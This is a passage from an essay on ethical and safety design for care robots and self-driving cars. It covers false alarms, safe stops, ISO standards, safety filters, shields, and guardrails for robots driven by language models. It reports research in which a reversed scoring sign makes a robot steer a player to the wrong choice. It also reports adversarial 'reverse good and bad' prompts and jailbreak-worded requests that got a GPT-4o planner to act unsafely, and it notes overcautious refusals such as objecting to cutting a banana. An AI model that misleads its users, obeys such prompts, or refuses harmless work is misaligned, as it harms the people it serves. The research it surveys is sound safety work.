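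| Response to every alarm | Falls prevented | Effect on the 999 people who were in no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Careful, the floor is wet" | 59 | They hear an unnecessary warning |
| Step into the way | 89 | About 20 of them fall |

If we only count falls, stepping in the way is better than warning, because it prevents a net 69 falls rather than 59. It prevents 89 falls but causes 20, all among people who would have been fine if the robot had left them alone. Someone who agrees with Foot will give the falls the robot causes more weight than those it fails to prevent. If each fall it causes counts twice as much, stepping in the way has a net benefit of only 49, so the warning is better. If each counts five times as much, stepping in the way is worse than doing nothing, because the 20 falls it causes outweigh the 89 it prevents. The warning is worthwhile in every case, although the robot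 makes about 17 unnecessary remarks for each fall it prevents.

A warning does little harm, partly because the person can easily recover from it, whereas they can't undo a fall if the robot knocks them over. Someone warned about a wet floor can look down, see that it is dry and walk on. If they have already seen the water, they lose a second or two.

However, the benefit may not last, because residents who hear ten false warnings for every true one may stop listening. If warnings come to prevent only 10% of detected falls instead of 60%, the robot prevents about 10 falls and makes 100 unnecessary remarks for each fall prevented. Designers therefore have a reason to reduce false alarms even when each one is almost harmless.

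A robot can raise the share of its alarms that are warranted by using initiative only where danger is more common. After a cleaner has mopped the hall, for example, perhaps 1 encounter in 20 is dangerous, and about 84% of the same detector's alarms would be warranted. The robot can also check each alarm a second time. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it confirms about 98 of the 99 true alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 91% of the confirmed alarms are warranted. The second check would need a different source of information, though, because two programs that use the same camera would probably make many of the same mistakes.

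The robot can often make its second check by asking the person. A question such as "Have you seen the water?" is also a polite way to begin. If they reply that they are on their way to mop it up, the robot has avoided a pointless intervention. If they keep walking without responding, it has a better reason to do more, as long as it asked early enough to leave time. Looking further ahead is valuable because it lets the robot start with the gentlest option.

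### From helper to cheat

The abilities that let a robot prevent harm could also let it cause harm. Vanderelst and Winfield illustrate this with a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and invites you to bet on which. Your robot assistant, Walter, can see through the cups. If you reach for the wrong one, Walter stops you and points to the right one.

They built a version of the game with two NAO humanoids, one as the assistant and the other standing in for the human player. Two marked spots on the floor replaced the cups. The assistant received the correct answer at the start of each trial. The player did not receive it and set off towards one of the spots. About once a second, the assistant predicted where the player was heading and compared five options: staying still, going to either spot, or pointing to either spot. It assumed the player would always follow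 its advice.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) set out the scoring in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. For each option *n*, the program calculates one value for the player, *q*ₙ,ₕ, and one for the robot, *q*ₙ,ₑ. Each is close to 1 if the player or the robot ends up far from the wrong place, and close to 0 if they end up at it. The option's total score *q*ₙ then depends on a single line:

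| Robot | Score | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₙ = *q*ₙ,ₕ | It pointed to the right place if the player was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise didn't interfere |
| Competitive | *q*ₙ = *q*ₙ,ₑ | It went to the right place itself, sometimes blocking the player |
| Aggressive | *q*ₙ = −*q*ₙ,ₕ | It pointed to the wrong place if the player was heading for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

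The aggressive robot gained nothing from its advice. A minus sign in its program gave the highest score to the outcome that was worst for the player. The rest of the program then selected advice that would lead to that outcome, and the player trusted the robot enough to follow it.

The demonstration was small, with three runs of each situation, and Vanderelst and Winfield call the result hardly surprising. It still matters for the choice between reactive and proactive designs. If someone reversed the output of a purely reactive check, the robot would permit harmful actions and block harmless ones, but another part of the controller would still have to propose the harmful actions. A robot that can look ahead and act on its own initiative could seek out opportunities to do harm.

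Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways a robot could come to behave unethically. A manufacturer could hide unethical behaviour in its robots to exploit customers, much as Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests. A user or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. An attacker could also hack the robots, which they consider the most serious risk because the attacker might change the ethical settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. They argue that explicitly ethical robots are especially vulnerable because a small number of rules control so much of their behaviour.

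Vanderelst and Winfield recommend preventing bad settings by fixing the rules so that neither users nor technicians can change them. They suggest protecting the rules from hackers by encrypting them or having the robot verify them with a secure server. A failed check would disable the whole robot in the 2016 version, but only its explicit ethics in the 2018 version. A robot that keeps running without its explicit ethics could be worse for residents who have come to depend on its warnings, so it should at least tell the staff. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that such measures would stop a determined attacker, and think that laws and regulation are necessary too.

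In the 2016 version, they still advocated ethical robots, provided that laws prevented misuse. By the 2018 version, they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, even with strong governance.

That conclusion may be too broad. Any robot that moves among people needs to predict where they are going, if only to avoid them, and an attacker could misuse that prediction even if the robot had no ethical rules. Removing the rules would make an attack harder, as Vanderelst and Winfield say, but it would also remove the help they provide. It would be better to limit what the robot can do unasked. If it can only speak, someone who reverses its score can make it give bad advice, as in the shell game, but can't make it push anyone.

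Making the rules unchangeable also conflicts with the answer to paternalism, which requires the robot to adapt to what each resident wants. Designers could let a resident turn off warnings about cigarettes but prevent anyone in the home from changing whose welfare the robot promotes or turning a plus sign in its rules into a minus.

### The case against moral machines

Some critics think robots shouldn't make moral judgments in the first place. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) are not convinced by any of the reasons researchers give for building robots that can reason morally without real-time human input. They argue that companies shouldn't develop such robots for sale until someone gives better reasons.

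One common argument for building moral machines is that they are inevitable, because robots will work in hospitals, care homes and other places where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a robot can work in such a place without having a moral role there. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also mention Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack. The operator decides what to do and remains responsible.

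Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject another reason for giving robots moral reasoning, which is that it would prevent robots from hurting people. Lift doors and lawnmowers can hurt people too, and engineers respond by adding sensors and guards or by restricting where people use them. If the aim is to prevent injuries, they say, the subject is safety, and calling the machine "moral" misleads people into believing that it cares about them. They give a similar answer to the claim that complex robots need moral judgment because nobody can predict everything they will do. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this is harmless because it can't do anything else.

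Their argument favours simpler remedies for the spill. The home could repair the leak, lay a non-slip floor or install an alarm that sounds when the floor is wet. A smoke alarm already protects people unprompted, without moral reasoning. Where such a device works, it is probably better than a robot with a simulator and a planner.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Adam Poulsen and seven co-authors, including both Andersons and Winfield, addressed the reasons one by one. They disagreed among themselves about several and pointed out that researchers have their own reasons for working on the subject, but they all thought the work had considerable scientific value. This supports the research more than it supports selling the robots, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted to stop. In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argued that there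 are strong reasons to continue developing such machines responsibly. They proposed asking which kinds of moral machine suit which settings and purposes, instead of accepting or rejecting them all.

A safety device is not enough when a robot has to weigh one concern against another. A wet-floor alarm has one job, but a care robot may have to choose between delivering medicine on time and preventing a possible fall, or between a smoker's wishes and a neighbour's health. Someone has to decide how it makes these choices, even if the rule is simply to call a nurse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this and still object to calling the robot a moral agent, since the people who wrote the rule made the moral judgment.

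Their concern about responsibility doesn't depend on the name. In Meier and colleagues' third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether it was a human or a machine. If residents' families see the robot as making its own decisions, they may blame the managers less for a fall that better staffing would have prevented. Corti suggests avoiding this by having the robot tell a carer what it has detected and letting the carer decide. That works when a resident has skipped lunch, but when someone is three steps from a puddle, the carer's decision would come too late, so the home has to decide beforehand that the robot may call out.

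## Safe stops, safety filters and look-ahead in robot safety design

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would leave preventing injuries to safety engineers. In factories, engineers usually make a dangerous robot stop when somebody comes near. For example, a light curtain around the workspace may halt the robot as soon as a person crosses it. This works well for an arm bolted to the floor, because a stationary arm can't hit anyone and the workpiece can wait. Engineers can also test the stop without knowing what task the robot will have or why the person came in.

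The ethical governor's null response is often a stop too. In both cases, the designer assumes that a motionless robot is a safe one.

### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose a care robot is lifting a resident out of bed when a visitor walks up. If the robot freezes, the resident hangs in the air until somebody helps her. If stopping cuts the power and the brakes can't hold her weight, the robot drops her. The robot should instead lower her onto the bed or a chair, whichever is nearer. A car that stops in a live motorway lane may be hit from behind, so it needs to reach the hard shoulder or an exit before stopping.

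A humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its joints just to stand. Its emergency stop must therefore be a movement that ends in a balanced stance, and from a fast run or a sharp turn there may be no such movement. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid, along with two estimators that predict whether a stop will succeed. One estimates the probability that the robot will come to rest before it falls. The other gives a danger score, trained using the robot's height, tilt and speed. After a stop command, the robot tries to stay upright only if the probability is at least 0.95 and the danger score is at most −0.3 for five consecutive readings, spanning about a tenth of a second. Otherwise, it damps its joints and goes down.

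In simulation, the team started the robot from 179,650 poses and movements recorded from people, and it stopped successfully from 96.4% of them. It succeeded less often at speeds of around 2 to 3 metres per second.

In another simulated test, 797 of 16,161 attempts to stop ended in a fall. The estimators would have approved only 31 of those 797, but they would also have rejected 1,491 attempts that succeeded. A robot that always tried to stop would have fallen 797 times, while one that followed the estimators would have fallen 2,288 times, all but 31 of them deliberately. Following the estimators is an improvement only if a deliberate fall is much gentler, both for the robot and for anyone beside it. Long and colleagues used a very basic falling controller and left the design of a better one to others.

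They also triggered 150 stops on a physical robot, 30 during each of five movements. The hardest movement led to 28 falls, and each of the three easiest led to between one and three. The paper reports inconsistent results for the second hardest, with one fall in its list of counts but a 50% failure rate in its comparison with the simulation. The team did not record the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the estimators' own output, so these trials are a weak check on the estimators.

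A humanoid in mid-stride may be unable to stop until its foot lands. Long and colleagues' system does not include waiting as an option. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes using a similar monitor before anyone orders a stop, so that it can intervene while the robot can still stop safely.

### What the standards cover

The international standards body ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for companies that install robots in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition. Designers now have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, protect networked robots against unauthorised access, and meet more detailed requirements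 for the control functions that safety depends on. Part 2 also incorporates some of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, including its rules on separation distance.

The care robot falls outside ISO 10218. Part 1 excludes healthcare robots, service robots that interact with the public, consumer products for the home, and equipment for lifting or transporting people.

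The relevant standard for service robots is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition, which covers personal care robots, was still in force in June 2026, when its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting formal approval. The new text sets requirements for robots in personal and professional use, including conditions for physical contact with people, but does not cover industrial or medical uses. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for transporting people or for robots in road traffic. The designer of a robot that lifts residents would therefore have to look elsewhere, for example to standards for hoists and medical devices.

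BS 8611, a British standard revised in 2023, covers ethical hazards. BSI (2023), the UK's standards body, describes these as broader than physical hazards because they include psychological and social ones. A care home could use the standard to consider whether false warnings frighten residents. But it gives guidance rather than requirements, and *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, an article about the previous edition, notes that nobody can claim to comply with it.

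Standards for humanoids are further behind. IEEE (2025), a professional body for engineers, points out that most robot standards assume the machine is fixed or stable when still. In June 2026, a committee was still reviewing a draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which applies only to industrial settings.

### The forecast inside a stop rule

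While a robot brakes, the person may keep walking towards it. ISO/TS 15066 therefore sets a protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) writes it as:

*S*ₚ = *v*ₕ(*T* + *v*/*a*) + *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, *v* the robot's speed towards the person, *T* the robot's reaction time, *a* its braking rate and *C* an allowance for sensing errors. The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. The second and third are how far the robot travels while reacting and while braking.

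Suppose the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and needs a sensing allowance of 0.2 metres. The person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the default walking speed in ISO/TS 15066.

| Robot's speed | Person's walking | Robot's reaction | Robot's braking | Sensing | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 1.76 m | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 0.20 m | 3.16 m |
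| 1.0 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 1.51 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.05 m | 0.06 m | 0.20 m | 0.87 m |

More than half of each distance comes from a forecast that the person will walk straight at the robot. Installations usually don't measure how fast people are moving, according to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), so engineers make the forecast in advance. If someone ran at 3 metres per second, the distance for a robot moving at 1 metre per second would need to be 2.35 metres instead of 1.51.

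The formula also gives a speed limit for any distance, so the robot can slow down before it has to stop. With the same figures, a robot one metre from a person may approach at up to 0.61 metres per second. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the outer field and stops if they enter the inner one.

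The result is only as accurate as the figures engineers put in. The survey *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for an arm moving at 5 metres per second, before allowing for errors in detecting the person. It assumes the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and travels 0.05 metres while braking, but an arm that braked evenly would travel 0.25 metres in that time. The calculation also leaves out 0.05 metres of uncertainty about the arm's own position, which the survey lists among its inputs. With both corrections, the distance is about 0.49 metres, more than twice the published figure.

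A better forecast can let a robot work closer to people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate everywhere the robot and the person could reach while the robot stops. With continuous measurements of the person's position, the robot can keep working when the person is only about 0.2 metres away.

A care robot sometimes has to touch people, which a separation rule forbids. ISO/TS 15066 also allows power and force limiting, which lets the robot touch a person if it moves slowly enough to keep the impact below a set limit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the speed limit depends on the part of the body the robot might hit.

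Neither method would protect the person in the hall from the puddle, because both forecast only harm from the robot's own movement. The separation rule allows the care robot to go faster as the person walks away from it.

### Staying where a safe action remains

A safety filter can protect against many other failures. It monitors the commands from a robot's controller and changes any that would make a failure unavoidable. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, distinguish states that are not yet failures from states that are safe. A drone flying at a wall too fast to avoid it has not yet crashed, but it is no longer safe. The *safe set* contains only states from which the robot can be controlled to prevent all future failures, so it excludes the physical equivalent of an ethical dead end.

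For example, a care robot is rolling towards the top of a staircase. Its speed is *v*, its distance from the edge is *d*, and it can brake at up to *a* = 1 metre per second squared. Its safety margin is:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. If it is 0.3 metres from the edge, all its wheels are still on the floor, but *h* is −0.2 and it will go over the edge even with full braking. A filter that only prohibited being past the edge would allow the robot to reach this state.

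Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a measure like *h* that is zero or more throughout the safe set. In every safe state, at least one available command must satisfy the barrier condition:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero and must not shrink at all once it reaches zero. Of the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter selects the one closest to what the controller proposed.

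With α(*h*) = *h*, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second doesn't have to brake until it is 1.5 metres from the stairs. If it were still going at that speed, it would have to brake at half strength one metre from the edge and at full strength half a metre from it. This is smoother than leaving the controller unrestricted until the last moment and then braking fully. But if the floor is wet and the brakes work at a quarter of their usual strength, the robot needs two metres to stop, so a filter designed for a dry floor would start braking too late.

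Finding the safe set is usually the hardest part. The most general method that Hsu and colleagues describe needs so much computation that it is limited to about six continuous variables, unless engineers simplify or approximate the problem. Another approach starts with a backup controller that can stop the robot safely. Before allowing a command, the filter simulates the command followed by the backup. If the simulation ends safely, the filter allows the command, because the backup will still be available afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this kind by the states in which they do not override the main controller.

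An overcautious safety filter can make a robot useless. A robot in an unchanging room can avoid every collision by never moving, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may not want it. They also recall early self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they couldn't find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic.

A safety filter is a reactive check that uses look-ahead. It takes the controller's command and evaluates it by what could happen later. Counting "a person has slipped" as a failure would not give the filter ethical initiative. Nothing the robot did could rule out every fall, so the safe set would be empty, and a planner that bans falls outright has the same problem. A filter can guarantee that the robot will stop before the stairs if it has accurate figures for the brakes, but helping somebody else requires a forecast of what that person will probably do.

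### Looking ahead at design time

An engineer can work out which actions are dangerous before a robot starts work, so that the robot only has to make a simple check. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call such a check a *shield*. They designed it for software that learns by trial and error, which might otherwise try dangerous actions to learn their effects.

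A *preemptive shield* removes unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses. At the entrance to the corridor where a bed might trap the care robot, this shield would offer only actions such as waiting or taking the long route. A *post-posed shield* lets the agent choose, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe. An engineer can add this kind to an agent that has finished learning. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield selects the first safe one.

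To build either kind of shield, the engineer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings can make any move the model allows, and finds every state from which the agent can always avoid breaking the rule. The shield blocks any action that might lead out of those states.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Up to 1 litre per second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it has to stay that way for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This is because the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again:

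93 + 3 × 2 = 99

While the tank is running, the shield only has to compare the water level with set limits. The program did the forecasting earlier, when it worked out those limits. So a check made after the agent has chosen an action can still prevent a problem several steps away.

The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If a new pump delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* suggests one way to keep a design-time forecast up to date. A camera records over time where people go in a robot's workplace, and the method uses that record to propose new safety settings. A care home could similarly record when staff move beds and recalculate the corridor limits when the pattern changes.

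Recent software makes shields easier to build, at least in simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically from a simulated grid and computes the shield once, before training. A real care home has no ready-made simulation to convert, so someone still has to decide what the model includes.

### Slowing before a blocked view

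Looking ahead can also keep a simple emergency check useful. Suppose a self-driving car is passing a parked van that hides part of the pavement, and a child runs out 12 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to react and can brake at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed when the child appears | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | The car hits the child at about 40 km/h |
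| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | The car stops 2.9 m short |

The emergency brake works equally well at 30 and 50 kilometres per hour. But at 50, the car was already going too fast to protect a child who ran out, so it had to slow down while the road still looked clear. Driving 40 metres at 30 instead of 50 kilometres per hour adds about two seconds to the trip.

An ethical trajectory planner has to determine whether a risk is large enough to justify a delay. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that compares possible paths by how they distribute risk among road users. The planner combines five principles: minimising total risk, prioritising whoever is worst off, treating people equally, accounting for responsibility, and setting a maximum acceptable risk. The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied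 by the harm it would cause.

In the van example, suppose (the numbers are invented) there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a child will run out, and the harm at 40 kilometres per hour is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk is then 60 millionths. Slowing down creates a 1 in 20,000 chance that the car behind will bump into this one, with a harm of 0.1, which is a risk of 5 millionths. A planner that minimises total risk will therefore slow down.

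This comparison depends on two decisions by the designer. If the planner counts only the road users it can see, it treats the hidden child's risk as zero and the car keeps its speed. The car would also keep its speed if the planner gave only a twentieth of the normal weight to the risk faced by people who cause danger by stepping into the road, because the 60 millionths would become 3 millionths. That discount might be reasonable for an adult who deliberately runs across a motorway, but it is hard to defend for a child behind a van.

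*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies Geisslinger and colleagues' risk model and adds an improved network for predicting other road users' paths. Better predictions should help the car compare risks to people it has detected. They won't help with a child hidden behind a van unless the planner also considers people who might be there, because the network needs earlier movements to predict a path. Hsu and colleagues warn more generally that statistical assessments can overlook rare, extreme events in driving. A car that ignores people who might be hidden could pass thousands of vans at full speed before its record showed the mistake.

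### A combined design for the care robot

The care robot could use several of these methods at once. Fixed checks suit dangers that depend mainly on the robot's own movement and that engineers can model in advance. When a danger depends on where a particular person is going, the robot needs to look ahead as it works. The home also has to decide beforehand who may authorise the robot to act without being asked.

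| Hazard | Who looks ahead, and when | What the robot does | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting someone nearby | Engineers, at design time | It slows down, then stops | The manufacturer |
| Driving off the stairs | Engineers, at design time | A safety filter applies the brakes | The manufacturer |
| Getting trapped in the corridor | Engineers, with updates when bed movements change | A shield removes the corridor from its options | The manufacturer and the care home |
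| Leaving a resident hanging during a lift | The robot, before and during each lift | It starts only if it can lower her from every point, and treats "stop" as "lower her" | The carer who requests the lift, with the resident's agreement |
| A resident walking towards a puddle | The robot, while it works | It calls out, and may take up a position in the way | The care home, in advance |
| A resident smoking | The care home, when it agrees a care plan | It asks about the risk and remembers the answer | The resident, unless the smoke endangers someone else |

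Nobody in the home should be able to turn off the first two checks, and they should also apply when the robot is trying to help. This rules out some rescues. A robot following Winfield and colleagues' rule could choose a low-speed collision to keep a person out of a hole, but a care robot that must keep its distance could not. The restriction is sensible if most of the robot's alarms are false.

The robot can still block the person's path if it acts early enough. Suppose the person is 6 metres from the puddle and walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second. The robot is 2 metres from a spot on their path, 1 metre before the water. If it asks "Have you seen the water?" and sets off at once at 1 metre per second, it reaches the spot after two seconds, while the person is still 2.6 metres away. If it waits two seconds for an answer before moving, the person would be only 20 centimetres away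 when it arrived, so the separation rule would stop it before it got there. The robot should therefore start moving as it speaks, and turn back if the person says they have seen the puddle.

The home might prefer to let the robot only ask the question, not block anyone's way. A manager could reasonably set this limit in a corridor where frail residents might trip over the robot, and allow it to block the way in a wider hall. Residents could choose how the robot speaks to them, but one resident's choice should not switch off warnings for everyone else. If the robot's cameras or tracking fail, it should stop offering to block anyone's path and tell staff to watch the hall themselves.

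## Robots directed by language models

Engineers can build a check for every hazard they think of, but a home contains more hazards than anyone can list in advance. Language models may help because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including much about fires, falls and poisoning. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can apply that knowledge to what a robot's cameras show.

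### From an instruction to a movement

Google DeepMind divides the control of a robot between two models. As Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, works out the steps of a task and tracks progress. A second model turns language and images into motor control. In the three-level picture of a controller, the reasoning model breaks goals into tasks and the second model turns those tasks into motor actions.

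A model can plan one step at a time. In *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the instruction, the camera images, a list of objects it can handle, some examples and a record of its steps so far. It outputs one of 18 skills, such as opening something or placing one object on another. The simulated robot carries out the step, the cameras take new pictures, and the model chooses again.

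Whether a step is dangerous often depends on what is in the room. "Leave the kitchen" is harmless unless there is a pan on a lit hob. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) defines this kind of hazard precisely. Let *I* be the instruction, *K* the model's general knowledge and *O* what it observes. The function *h* is 1 if the information is enough to conclude that carrying out *I* would be unsafe, and 0 if not. A hazard is environment-grounded if:

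*h*(*I*, *K*) = 0 and *h*(*I*, *K*, *O*) = 1

In the paper's example, a robot is told to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. The neuro-symbolic governor for robot arms would miss every hazard of this kind because its only input is the written task.

A fixed list of dangerous combinations would become unmanageable. With 100 kinds of object and 20 actions, there are 4,950 pairs of objects and 99,000 ways to combine a pair with an action, even without accounting for who is in the room. Designers have instead tried giving the model written principles before it plans, checking the finished plan separately, and relying on the model to detect hazards as it works.

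### A constitution for robots

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "constitution" to mean a set of rules in ordinary language that a designer puts at the start of a model's prompt. They generated most of their constitutions from photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous change to a photograph, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.

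A program merged the rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with an earlier one. To amend a rule, a model described a case in which following it would be wrong, then rewrote the rule to cover that case. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring people might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on injury reports from American hospitals. The model is given a situation and an instruction and must decide whether the instruction is undesirable or breaks the constitution. The benchmark compares its answers with people's. In one case, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen unattended with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, using a generated constitution, correctly objected and proposed turning the stove off first.

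The researchers also tested each constitution with a prompt that told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution. The March 2025 scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the whole benchmark.

| Constitution | Agreement with people, normal prompt | Agreement with people, reversed prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
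| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's main result of 84.3% is the average in the last row. Under normal conditions, the constitution that achieved it improved agreement by only about 4 percentage points over having none. This comparison is also uneven, because without a constitution the model answered a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable. The best-scoring constitution is about 298,000 characters long, which would slow down every decision. The two lines about a good person, which total 929 characters, did slightly better with a normal prompt.

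Some of the generated rules call for ethical initiative, such as "I should proactively identify and address potential issues related to my tasks." The benchmark tests a reactive check, in which the model only judges instructions that someone else has written, so it can't show whether a robot with this rule would turn off a hob that nobody had mentioned. The score also combines missed dangers with false alarms. In a live demonstration over video, the model objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item.

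### The second ASIMOV benchmark

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a successor, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a rule about the robot's own limits. Many of the hazards have nothing to do with the robot. In one scenario, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's case, and the model has to judge what would happen if the robot told her.

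GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging how an action would change the danger, where the best score was 74%. With video instead of written descriptions, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. The video results are more relevant to home robots, which have to rely on their cameras.

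The researchers also asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human consensus in 56% of videos. This measure counts early and late answers equally, although intervening 0.4 seconds after the last possible moment would be useless. Jindal and colleagues call an answer proactive if it falls in the half-second before the human one and reactive if it falls in the half-second after. These terms describe only timing, so a robot that only checks proposed actions could still be "proactive" in this sense.

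The images test whether a model follows written rules when choosing something. For example, a rule might prohibit the robot from lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and the model has to point to objects the robot can safely pick up. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of responses included an object that broke the rule, so putting a rule in the prompt is a weak safeguard by itself. Giving the models more time to reason generally reduced violations. Training one of Google's robot models on just 200 examples with worked reasoning brought its violation rate below that of every other model tested.

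### Fitting rules to the room and replacing a plan

A designer can instead enforce the rules outside the planner. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, an ethical layer that adapts general rules to the robot's surroundings. In the experiments, the general rules were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

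The robot keeps a map of places, objects and the routes between them. A language model separate from the planner reads the rules and the map, works through each rule step by step, and writes formulas in linear temporal logic. It never receives the user's request, so the wording of a request can't influence the formulas. If the care robot's map showed that the resident in room 4 had asked for privacy, the privacy rule might become:

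always not goto(room 4)

RoboGuard combines the formulas into one requirement, φ_safe, which is met only if every formula holds. It converts φ_safe into a state machine, whose states are marked safe or unsafe, and runs the plan through it step by step. If the plan ends in a safe state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies φ_safe. According to the paper, the replacement follows the original plan as far as possible, but the published algorithm builds it from φ_safe alone. If the algorithm is taken literally, a robot that planned to enter room 4 and then fetch a cup from the kitchen might not fetch the cup, even though doing so is harmless.

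Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the substitute always satisfies the formulas, but this ensures safety only if the formulas are right. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model had omitted formulas, for instance when it needed to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers removed the step-by-step reasoning, the rate of unsafe plans in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

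The main simulation used 70 requests for harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, in three kinds of surroundings. When the requests were worded to get past its own safeguards, the GPT-4o-based planner produced unsafe behaviour in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard stayed at or below 5.2% in harder tests. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

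It also allowed all ten safe tasks, both in simulation and on the real robot. This is encouraging but weak evidence that it rarely intervenes unnecessarily, since a guard that wrongly blocked 10% of safe tasks would still allow all ten about a third of the time.

The harmful behaviour in these experiments always began with someone's request. RoboGuard looks ahead by examining the whole plan, but it is still a reactive check. A designer could add a rule that produces "eventually turn off the hob" if the map recorded that the hob was lit, but the experiments include no such case. RoboGuard also relies on an accurate map, so it does not protect a person missing from the map.

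A guard model may also be right to block an action but give the wrong reason. *EMBGuard* (2026) requires a guard model to name the physical hazard as well as judge whether the action is safe, and an evaluator compares the named hazard with the correct one. If a guard blocked the use of a stove because of a nearby knife but missed the oil bottle on the stove, a test that recorded only "safe" or "unsafe" would count this as a success.

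### Taking precautions at the right moment

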